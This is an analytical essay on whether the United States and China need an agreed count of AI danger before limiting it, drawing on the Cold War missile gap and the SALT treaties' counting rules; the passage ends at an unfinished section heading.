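# Counting Warheads and Measuring AI: Whether Rivals Need an Agreed Measure of a Danger Before They Limit It

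## The claim that a danger must be countable before rivals will limit it

In arms control, states limit the building, number or use of their own weapons, usually on condition that a rival does the same. The best-known agreements are those the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) reached from 1972 onwards. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. Many of these agreements capped the number of missile launchers, bombers and, eventually, warheads. Governments now worry about artificial intelligence (AI) too, and officials and scholars ask whether the United States and China could limit its dangers in the same way. A common reply is that they cannot, or cannot yet, because nobody knows how to count the danger.

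A satellite can photograph a missile launcher, which is the silo, submarine tube or mobile unit that fires the missile. The danger from an AI system can't be photographed, so analysts infer it from test scores, the computing power used to build the system and expert opinion, which often conflict. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), who was national security adviser to President Biden, contrasts counting missiles and warheads, which have detectable signatures, with counting algorithms. With nuclear weapons, he writes, "you basically knew what you were dealing with".

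If the reply is right that rivals must be able to count a danger before they will limit it, diplomats should wait for engineers to find a way to count it. Otherwise, waiting wastes years in which the two governments might have agreed on something.

### What a count of warheads measures

A threat assessment is a judgment about how much danger a state faces. It has four parts that people tend to confuse. Capability is what the other side's weapons could do, and intent is what the other side means to do with them. Consequence is the harm that would result, and probability is the chance of that harm within a stated period.

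A count of warheads (the nuclear explosives themselves, as distinct from the missiles and bombers that carry them) directly measures only part of capability, since it leaves out accuracy and readiness. Combined with the warheads' yields, it also helps in estimating consequence, because physicists know roughly what an explosion of a given yield does to a city. A count doesn't measure intent. Britain and France own several hundred warheads between them, and the United States does not regard them as a threat. Even as the superpowers learned more about each other's arsenals, they never agreed on a figure for the probability of nuclear war. Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) argue that preventing nuclear war depends more on politics than on the quality or quantity of weapons, which would mean that even a perfect count leaves out the larger part of the danger.

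The four parts are related differently in AI. Tests give evidence about capability and expert surveys about probability, while intent matters somewhat less. As Sullivan points out, arms control dealt chiefly with states that threatened other states, whereas AI also brings threats from terrorists and from misaligned systems, which pursue aims their makers never intended. A misaligned system could do great harm even if the government of the country that built it wished none. Two rivals might find that danger easier to discuss, because neither has to accuse the other of anything, but they would not find it easier to measure.

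According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a state either has nuclear weapons or it does not, and even the oldest and crudest one changes its standing in the world, whereas the strategic value of AI is a matter of degree. Adding up warheads, old and new, therefore gives a meaningful total, but a total number of AI models means very little.

### Legibility and common knowledge

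A danger is legible when observers can express it in a form that all parties read in much the same way. Both physical measurement and agreed rules can help. Satellites could see launchers but not the warheads inside the missiles, so negotiators had to agree on how many warheads to count for each missile type. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the SS-25, which was allowed and looked the same from outside. Trained experts on either side could check such a reading against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing comparable for AI. Researchers who try to read a neural network's inner workings do not yet have evidence that the whole field would accept.

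Legibility matters to rivals because it affects what each knows about what the other knows. Suppose two governments, A and B, are deciding whether to forgo a type of AI model that could help terrorists make a pathogen. Each would forgo it if at least 70% sure that the other would too.

Suppose A's scientists run a test and discover the danger, while B has run no test. A's knowledge is private. Now suppose B's scientists have run the same test and got the same result, but neither government knows what the other has found, and each puts the chance that the other has found the danger at one half. The knowledge is now shared, but A still goes ahead. B would build the model if it didn't know of the danger, so A can be at most 50% sure that B will refrain, and B reasons the same way about A. Next, a spy tells A that B has the result. But A knows that B is unaware of the spy and still thinks there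 is an even chance that A has found the danger. A therefore expects B to go ahead, and goes ahead too.

The doubts disappear only if the two teams run the test in one room and watch each other read the result. The result is then common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that it knows, and so on. Common knowledge makes mutual restraint possible in the example but does not guarantee it, because both sides will still build the model if each expects the other to cheat. A figure that two governments write into a treaty is about as close to common knowledge as governments can get.

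### The claim in four premises

The claim that rivals need a count is seldom set out in full. Put together from the arguments that writers make for it, it runs like this:

1. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's weapons.
2. From the counts they formed a shared view of how large the danger was.
3. Because they shared that view, they turned their fear into restraint, that is, into limits that each accepted on its own arms.
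4. AI offers no such count.

The conclusion is that the United States and China will not restrain themselves over AI until somebody supplies a measure that both accept. This does not follow from the premises as they stand, which describe one way that fear can lead to restraint but do not show that it is the only way.

The premise that the superpowers could count each other's weapons holds up better than one might expect, but only once they had satellites. In the late 1950s Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour while they had very little idea how many long-range missiles it owned. Even after satellites settled that question, the two sides went on arguing over troop numbers in Central Europe and the size of underground nuclear tests.

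It is harder to establish whether the counts produced the shared view, because two governments that already accepted a rough balance may have found it easy to agree on numbers. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that some of the strategic agreements rested partly on an acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability. The place to look for an answer is the negotiations that led to the ceilings in SALT and START, the main treaties on long-range weapons.

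Cases without an agreed count can help show whether rivals need one to move from a shared view of a danger to restraint. These include the renunciation of biological weapons, the forecasts of "nuclear winter", and the withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. If states limited themselves in these cases, a count was not necessary. Laboratory experiments and formal models of cooperation can also help test this step, because they can vary how much the players know about a danger while holding everything else fixed.

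The most disputed premise is that AI has nothing to count. The candidate measures are training compute (the total arithmetic that went into training a model), tests of what models can do, and expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks that governance modelled on nuclear controls may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a category error to apply "count-and-cap" logic to AI, because AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete over its inputs (computing power, chip factories and talent). But computing power and chip factories are physical and can be counted, so the objection is stronger against caps than against counting.

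### What scholars of the nuclear analogy hold

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 English-language works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She included only works that engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory and use it to make recommendations for AI, so the sample leans towards writers who think the comparison is worth making. Even so, these works stress how AI differs from nuclear weapons, since software is intangible, private firms lead the field, progress is fast and verification is hard. Her main finding is that the analogy is useful even if the two cases are not closely alike, because it supplies concepts, offers warnings from past failures and makes bold proposals thinkable. On this view, researchers can learn even from a nuclear method that would fail for AI.

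Several of these works contrast today's disagreement about AI risk with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. Their argument concerns consensus and does not involve a count. The destruction of one city by one bomb gave the whole world the same picture of the consequences.

The work in Hatz's review that comes closest to the claim is a RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance*. According to Hatz, it compares two episodes. In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under the control of an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded, in the study's account, because by then the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of the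 bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a multilateral agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of the benefits of collective restraint.

This supports the idea that rivals need a shared view, at least for a deal among many states, but gives much less support to the idea that they need an agreed number. Two governments can recognise mutual vulnerability without agreeing on the size of either arsenal, and Hatz's summary mentions no count as a precondition.

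### Rival views

Some would say that rivals can limit a danger if they agree on its consequences, even without a measure of it. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required no measurement, although Sullivan says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. According to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), American and Chinese documents also overlap quite strongly on the risk that AI helps someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to some extent on cyberattacks.

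One problem with this view is that the Baruch Plan failed while memories of Hiroshima were fresh. The superpowers agreed about what the bomb could do, but only one of them had it. Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that states weigh a weapon's horror against its military value. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet most of the world has renounced chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals because nothing else serves the same military purpose. On this account, agreement about a weapon's harm will bring restraint when the weapon has little military value, and AI seems likely to have a great deal.

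Lamberth and Scharre themselves think that a measure helps but is not necessary. They list the ability to verify compliance as one factor in the success of arms control, alongside the clarity of the rule, the ability of states to keep to it and the number of states that must take part. The treaties against cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines have no formal inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs on a tacit understanding. The ban on blinding lasers depends on whether a laser was designed to blind, not on its power or any other technical property. These cases show that restraint is possible without a count, but most involve lesser weapons, so they are weaker evidence about whether it would survive where the stakes are highest. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* takes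 a similar view, that norms of behaviour could steady relations between rivals, though less concretely than verifiable limits on numbers.

Measurement could even make matters worse. Monitoring that confirms a rival's compliance may also reveal its weaknesses. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, describes how this could create a cycle in the case of AI. A government that fears what its rival might infer from data about its computing clusters restricts the data. The restriction leaves doubt about compliance. Opponents at home seize on the doubt and demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and revives the original fear. Better analytical tools speed up the cycle, because the same tools that catch a hidden training run can also extract secrets from innocent-looking records. Daley adds that verification cannot create an interest in restraint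 where none exists, and that a state which expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to let anyone measure it.

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree on a related point. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger lies in the uncertain period before very capable AI arrives, when states misjudge one another, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. If Kreps is right, a trustworthy measure would calm the rivalry even if no treaty followed. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, observes that leaders' beliefs about a rival's capabilities matter for stability whether or not those beliefs are true. That is a reason to ask who believed a measure as well as whether it was accurate.

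### Four questions for each case

Comparing a missile count with a test of an AI model requires asking the same questions about both. What did people measure, and which part of the threat did the measure relate to? Did one government trust it, or both, or only the experts who made it? How far apart were the parties' figures? Did the parties then show restraint?

Restraint here means a limit that a state accepts on its own arms or technology, whether by treaty or unilaterally. Summits and working groups do not qualify, because governments often talk about a danger without giving anything up. Where a limit came after a count, the count may have caused it, or the approach of parity may have brought about both. Only cases in which the number was wrong, disputed or missing can separate these explanations.

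## The missile gap, 1957–1961

In the late 1950s, Americans feared a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the land-based missiles that could reach the United States. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of papers that the CIA released on the affair, Bird and Bird conclude that the gap was in America's favour by 1961, and probably as early as 1959. ICBM launchers of that period were large fixed structures. Anyone who got near enough could have counted them, but Americans could not. Until the United States had satellites, its intelligence agencies had to estimate the number from indirect evidence.

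### Estimating missiles that nobody could see

The Soviet government announced its first successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. Before the year ended, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 if it rushed. The United States expected to have 65 by 1961.

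The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces the figure of 500 to an earlier scare about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 long-range Bison bombers. Air Force intelligence assumed about twice as many existed. It worked out the floor space of the Bison factory from German wartime photographs, and assumed that the workers did two shifts a day, that they would get faster with practice and that a second factory would follow. These assumptions produced an estimate of roughly 500 bombers by the early 1960s, which was also about the number American analysts thought the Soviets would need to attack their presumed targets.

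Edward Proctor's economists at the CIA checked this against the tail numbers in the attachés' photographs. They found planes numbered 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none numbered 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five, not ten, so the Air Force's estimate was about double what it should have been. Although the team had counted well, the Air Force gave way only after Sputnik, when it could worry about missiles instead. According to Kaplan, it then more or less replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the 500. Even the CIA's sceptics had not questioned the belief about Soviet aims behind that number.

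The agencies had some direct evidence about the missiles. They tracked test flights with a radar in Turkey and intercepted the signals that missiles sent back, and from these they inferred a missile's size, accuracy and explosive power. They could also count the tests. In August 1959 a panel of missile engineers reviewed the record for Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. It had expected 20 to 30 ICBM tests since the previous November and found 15. Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history of the dispute, recounts that the panel judged the Soviet programme "deliberate" and not a crash effort. But the agencies could infer little from the number of tests about the number of missiles in the field. The Soviets had decided to deploy very few of their first ICBM, the SS-6, but the agencies took its continued testing as a sign that deployment would follow.

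In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. That June, CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact.

### How far the agencies diverged

The agencies pooled their judgments in National Intelligence Estimates, in which any agency that disagreed could add a dissenting footnote. In February 1960 they approved an estimate whose main measure was missiles on launchers, since a missile without a launcher is no use in a surprise attack. The projected threat shrank, which made politicians suspicious. Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, explained that the agencies were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the Senate hearing, demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed.

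Meanwhile, the search for launch sites found almost nothing. A working group reviewed about 95 suspected locations in early 1960 and confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam. Roland Inlow of the CIA estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and no agency had seen signs of them. The Air Force replied that the other agencies were missing the evidence. In August 1960 the agencies issued an estimate with 36 dissenting footnotes and three rival forecasts for mid-1963, of 200, 400 and 700 missiles.

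The table gives launcher figures from before and after the satellite photographs came in. The February 1960 figures and the last row are from Parkinson and Potter.

| Who estimated, and when | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint estimate, February 1960 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force, February 1960 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
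| State Department, June 1961 | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
| Army and Navy, June 1961 | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| Air Force, June 1961 | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | none given | 75–125 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| Number later established | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The June 1961 estimate, NIE 11-8-61, is the most instructive because the dissenters explained themselves at length. Its text, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), acknowledges that analysts could not confirm any launch site outside the test range. They based the joint figure of 50 to 100 launchers on "our sense of the tempo of the program" and on a judgment of how much they had probably missed.

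The Army and Navy argued that the Soviets had few ICBM launchers for American intelligence to miss. The SS-6 was about twice the size of the American Atlas, used fuel that could not be stored in it, and depended on the railways. Building launchers for it would have been too large a project to go unnoticed. For other missiles, the Soviets had built a trial launch site at the test range before the first operational site or at the same time, but no trial site for the ICBM appeared at Tyuratam until 1960.

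The Air Force took the lack of evidence as a sign of effective Soviet secrecy. It claimed reasonably good evidence for 10 to 15 launch complexes in six areas, and it assumed that Soviet leaders wanted clear military superiority over the United States. The State Department's intelligence chief thought policymakers needed to know both the most likely size of the Soviet force and the largest size the evidence allowed, which he put at 200.

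Part of the disagreement was over whether to estimate the most missiles the Soviet Union might have, for cautious planning, or the most likely number. The first figure will always be higher, and both can be honest. The Air Force's figure depended on a theory of Soviet aims, which made it easy to explain away the failure to find launchers.

The services also had money at stake. A high estimate of the Soviet force justified a large American missile force, which the Air Force would own, while the Army and Navy competed for the same budget. Kaplan writes that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the Army and Navy's low estimates seriously, partly because of this rivalry and partly because the head of Navy intelligence had for years refused to believe in the Soviet atomic bomb. Yet the Army and Navy came closest to the true number. They may have been as self-interested as the Air Force,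 but their argument about the size of the construction job was sound, and colleagues who judged the estimates by who gained from them dismissed the most accurate ones.

People's beliefs also depended on which figures reached them. President Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what became of the bomber scare, and the answer made him doubt the missile scare too. Senator Stuart Symington and most other Democrats heard only the Air Force's numbers. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, stopped receiving the joint estimates after 1958. They tested their conclusions against attacks by as few as 150 Soviet missiles, which they considered a low number, without knowing that some agencies predicted only 50.

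### What the satellites changed

The CIA's U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956, but they had covered too little ground to settle whether there was a missile gap. A photograph of one base is enough to show that a missile force exists, but analysts have to look everywhere it might be to rule one out. The flights over Soviet territory ended when the Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960.

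Corona, the first American photographic reconnaissance satellite, had its first fully successful mission that August. According to Bird and Bird, that mission brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but they covered far more territory. By the summer of 1961 they had improved enough for analysts to identify launch complexes and rule out many suspected sites.

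Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that spring that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force barely existed. By then the agencies had also detected tests of a smaller missile, the SS-7. These tests suggested that they had found so few launchers because the Soviets were waiting for a missile that was easier to deploy than the SS-6. Penkovskiy's word alone had not been enough to correct the June estimate, which remained far too high.

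On 21 September 1961 the agencies issued a new estimate, NIE 11-8/1-61, published in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers and expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963. They judged that they had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to deploy ICBMs, and the upper figure of 25 allowed for launchers they had not found. They had positively identified three complexes under construction, and at the most advanced, Yur'ya, they could see eight launchers in four pairs.

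The Air Force still dissented. Its estimate for mid-1961 had fallen from at least 120 launchers to about 50 in a little over three months, but it expected 100 in mid-1962 and 250 in mid-1963. Its reasons, given in the fuller text that the State Department released, include the continued test firings and the possibility that the Soviets had adapted the new launch pads for the old missile. It also argued that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial ICBM force. Here the Air Force inferred capability from intent when the agencies could at last observe capability more directly, and it overlooked the possibility that Khrushchev was bluffing.

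Even the September figure was too high. Later analysis found that the Soviets had deployed four ICBM launchers in mid-1961, and by October 1963 the agencies, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), put the whole SS-6 deployment at four launchers at one complex. The September figure included launchers at the test range and the later one apparently does not, so the two aren't fully comparable. In mid-1963 the Soviets had 91 launchers, well inside the range the September analysts had predicted and far below the Air Force's 250.

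The estimate of medium-range missiles hardly changed. In June the agencies had estimated that about 250 to 300 would be ready for launching in the very near future. In September they put the number of operational medium-range launchers at 250 to 300, with greater confidence. These missiles had ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles, and most could hit NATO countries in Europe. The photographs showed that they stood at fixed sites, not with mobile units as the agencies had thought. Although the danger to American cities had turned out much smaller than Washington feared, the danger to Western Europe was about as large as before.

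### What the correct count did

Khrushchev had gained from outsiders' inability to count his missiles. The analysts of June 1961 observed that Soviet leaders had begun to use their ICBMs for intimidation before they had any ready to fire, and had impressed much of the world. This is an American interpretation of his motives, though Penkovskiy, from inside the Soviet defence ministry, described the same bluff. The bluff could work only while outsiders could not check it. A state with few weapons may therefore have more reason to resist counting than a state with many, a possibility relevant to disputes among outsiders over how many AI chips China makes.

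But Khrushchev's bluff helped to bring about a real American lead, because it persuaded Americans that he had hundreds of missiles on the way. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once.

Washington soon let Khrushchev know that the bluff had failed. On 25 September 1961, four days after the new estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop reported that the Soviets had well under 50 ICBMs. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced American nuclear superiority in a speech in Virginia. He said the United States could strike back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in striking first. The Soviet leaders had always known how few missiles they had, and the Americans had now deliberately shown them that they knew it too. This made the inferiority of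 the Soviet ICBM force close to common knowledge.

The Soviets did not show restraint afterward. In 1962 Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, and historians commonly cite his shortage of missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil as one of his motives. By October 1963 the American agencies counted 105 to 120 operational Soviet ICBM launchers outside the test range and expected 400 to 700 in all by mid-1969. The Soviets built more than that. The American announcement did not obviously slow this growth, but it can't have caused all of it, since the Soviets had begun work before December 1961 on all 18 of the complexes that the agencies had found by 1963.

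American programmes did not shrink either. In March 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress for money to speed up Minuteman, a new ICBM, and Polaris, a missile fired from submerged submarines. He did not reverse course when the September estimate showed no gap, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 41 Polaris submarines. The best argument for the count is that it may have limited this growth slightly. Bird and Bird write that the new estimate gave the Pentagon a basis for rationalising its purchases in 1962 and 1963, and the Air Force had wanted several thousand ICBMs.

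This episode is good evidence that an accurate count is not enough to bring about restraint. It is much weaker evidence about whether rivals need an agreed count, because the two governments never agreed on one. The Americans made theirs in secret and then used it to embarrass the Soviets. The count also gave neither side a reason to stop, since the United States was ahead and saw no need for a limit, and a freeze would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind.

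Estimates of future Soviet forces mattered as well as counts of existing ones. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about the forces the Soviets planned to build. In 1961 he knew that they had few missiles but had the factories to make many more. Because missiles take years to build, governments arm against the force they expect a rival to have by the time their own missiles are ready. Satellites cannot photograph that future force, but a treaty can limit it, and satellites can then check whether the rival stays within the limit.

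## How SALT and START made nuclear arsenals countable

After 1961 American officials knew from photographs roughly how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but the two governments had no shared count. They built one through arms control negotiations over the next half-century. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and led to agreements in 1972 and 1979. The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks led to the START I treaty in 1991, and New START followed in 2010. Negotiators first counted launchers, and they did not count the warheads that missiles actually carried until New START.

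### The launcher freeze of 1972

The Soviet Union would not admit inspectors, so the negotiators needed limits that each side could check from outside the other's territory. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* mentions intensive research into how to do this. The two governments settled on "national technical means", meaning a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts. In the Interim Agreement, the part of SALT I that covered offensive weapons, each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or deliberately hide weapons from them. This promise mattered as much as the satellites, because a government could hide a building site under a roof.

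Satellites could detect silos but not warheads, so the negotiators used launchers as an easily measured proxy. Some governments now use computing power in a similar way to decide which AI models to regulate.

The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) contains no total for ICBM launchers. Each side agreed not to start building more fixed ones after 1 July 1972. The United States had 1,054. The Soviet Union accepted the freeze at a level that only the United States had stated. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives 1,618 silos as the Soviet limit, but an account of the signing republished by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls 1,618 an "estimated" figure, which included silos under construction.

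The negotiators did set numerical limits for submarines. The United States could go from 656 missile tubes to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, if each retired older launchers in exchange. The agreement left out bombers, in which the Americans had a large lead.

Even a number that both sides accepted could be ambiguous. The delegations agreed that neither side would enlarge its silos by more than 10 to 15 per cent of their present dimensions, but they didn't say whether this applied to one dimension or to all. Widening a silo by 15 per cent increases its volume by 32 per cent (1.15 squared is about 1.32), and deepening it by 15 per cent as well brings the increase to 52 per cent. The SALT II treaty, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (American Presidency Project), removed the ambiguity by limiting the increase in volume to 32 per cent.

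### How warheads multiplied under the freeze

While diplomats were counting launchers, engineers were learning to put several warheads on one missile and send each to its own target, a technology called MIRV. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of how the United States used arms control to its own advantage, the Americans deployed their first MIRVs in 1970 and the Soviets their first MIRVed ICBM in 1974. The Interim Agreement did not restrict the technology.

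Washington understood this. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Henry Kissinger's office prepared for defending the agreement at home, point out that the freeze affected no current American programme and that MIRVs would take the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 without new silos. This is roughly what happened. In 1979 the United States declared 550 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs and 504 for other ICBMs. With three warheads on each MIRVed missile and one on each of the others, that makes 550 × 3 + 504 = 2,154 warheads.

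The Soviet arsenal grew faster. The Soviet Union had no launchers for MIRVed ICBMs in 1972 and 608 by June 1979. Even at four warheads each, the lowest number that START I later assigned to a Soviet MIRVed ICBM, those launchers could hold more than 2,400 warheads. In September 1990 the Soviet Union had 1,398 ICBM launchers, 220 fewer than the Americans had estimated in 1972, but under the START I rules they counted as holding 6,612 warheads.

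The number of launchers had become a poor proxy for the danger, and freezing it may have made matters worse. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. An attacker who fires everything destroys at most 500 silos and has no missiles left. If each missile carries ten warheads instead, 200 missiles are enough to attack all 1,000 silos, and the attacker keeps 800 in reserve. A limit on silos caps the number of targets while warheads multiply, so it increases the temptation to strike first. Thomas Schelling, an economist whose 1961 book with Morton Halperin gave arms control much of its theory, recognised the problem.

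Whether the two sides could have banned MIRVs is still in dispute. According to Kissinger's notes, the Americans wanted to ban testing and deployment, while the Soviets wanted to ban production and deployment but refused the inspections needed to check a production ban. An American delegate later interviewed by WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, thought a ban on testing would have been enough, because each side could watch the other's tests. Senior Soviet officials told him they believed their government would have agreed, but he said Kissinger was not sure enough of this to let the delegation try. The Soviet officials risked nothing by saying so afterwards. If the delegate was right, though, the two sides could have used observable tests to limit the most dangerous weapon of the decade, and chose not to at a time when the United States was ahead.

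### The data base of 1979

In November 1974 President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, met at Vladivostok and agreed on equal ceilings for a new treaty. Each side could have up to 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles (ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers), of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). The two governments had not yet exchanged official counts of their weapons.

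That came with SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Carter signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces a memorandum that lists the agreed numbers as of 1 November 1978. The totals in the last row are the sums of the launchers and bombers.

| Agreed data, 1 November 1978 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
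| of which for MIRVed missiles | 550 | 576 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| of which for MIRVed missiles | 496 | 128 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| All delivery vehicles | 2,284 | 2,504 |

By the day of signature the Soviet figures for MIRVed missiles had risen to 608 on land and 144 at sea.

The table does not list warheads. The negotiators dealt with them through a counting rule, which assigns an agreed number or category to a weapon regardless of what it actually carries. Once either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if some carried a single warhead. Analysts could watch the tests and then needed only to identify each missile's type. The negotiators also limited the number of warheads on any type to the largest number its owner had tested on it.

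According to a history of SALT II on the Federation of American Scientists' site, the Soviet figures were meant to ensure that both sides applied the rules in the same way. The United States neither required them for verification nor relied on them. If Moscow had declared 576 MIRVed launchers when American analysts had counted 600, the difference would have shown that the two governments were classifying something differently.

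At a 1994 conference, whose transcript appears in Savranskaya and Welch's *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington throughout the SALT talks, said that the Soviet side never offered a figure for its own nuclear arms. It waited for the Americans to propose one, then agreed to it, objected to it or adjusted it. "All the numbers were American", he said, and so were the names of the missiles. His colleagues in the Foreign Ministry learned what they knew about nuclear war from American sources, because the General Staff did not tell them its plans.

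Dobrynin's claim is wrong for the talks as a whole. The head of the Soviet delegation signed a declaration of Soviet forces in 1979, and the START I declarations were far more detailed. But the claim fits the SALT I documents well, since the Interim Agreement gives no figure for Soviet ICBMs. Dobrynin was also describing what diplomats knew, and the generals kept the number of missiles from the negotiators.

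### Two quarrels that counting could not settle

The United States and the Soviet Union could both count the Tu-22M, a Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire, but they disagreed about what kind of bomber it was. The Soviets called it a medium-range aircraft, while many Americans thought it could reach the United States and wanted it under the 2,400 ceiling. SALT II left it out, and Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. At that rate, the Soviet Union could build about 195 more Backfires before the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1985, compared with the 156 heavy bombers it had declared.

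The dispute over throw-weight, the payload a missile can deliver, including its warheads, guidance and decoys, was more fundamental. Soviet missiles were much bigger than American ones, so the Soviet Union could in principle put more warheads on each. In 1972 the United States wanted to define a "heavy" missile, but the Soviet Union refused to agree on a definition. By 1979 the two sides had agreed that a missile was heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM on either side.

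American critics were not satisfied. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, argued in a widely read article that Soviet throw-weight would let Moscow destroy America's land-based missiles and threaten to win a war. *Negotiating Primacy* objects that those missiles carried only about a quarter of the country's strategic warheads. By 1980 half of America's warheads were on submarines, which are very hard to find, while the Soviet Union kept about 75 per cent of its warheads on land-based missiles. On that view, the Soviet Union had more to fear from a first strike. Both arguments use accurate figures but differ over which part of the forces matters.

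The same happened inside the American government. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter alleged that official estimates grossly understated the Soviet threat. He had a point, because the Soviets had built more ICBMs in the late 1960s than the agencies had predicted. *Arms Control Discourse*, a thesis on the period, traces the "Team B" exercise to the pressure that followed his allegation. In that exercise, in 1976, CIA director George Bush let outside critics write their own assessment from the same secret evidence its analysts used. The best-known panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes and including Nitze, argued that the CIA counted Soviet hardware and neglected Soviet aims. It concluded that Soviet leaders sought superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

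Some of the panel's reasoning resembled the Air Force's in 1961. When it found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a new kind of submarine detector, it suggested that they might have deployed one that Americans had failed to notice. It also expected about 500 Backfires by early 1984, roughly twice as many as there turned out to be. But it was right about some things. After the Cold War, researchers working for the Pentagon interviewed former Soviet officials, and the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that the Soviets had striven for superiority, especially in numbers of ICBMs. The interviews also suggest that this build-up led American analysts to exaggerate how aggressive Soviet intentions were. Both teams in 1976 had good counts of launchers but could not learn from them why the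 Soviets wanted so many.

### Inspectors and attributed warheads

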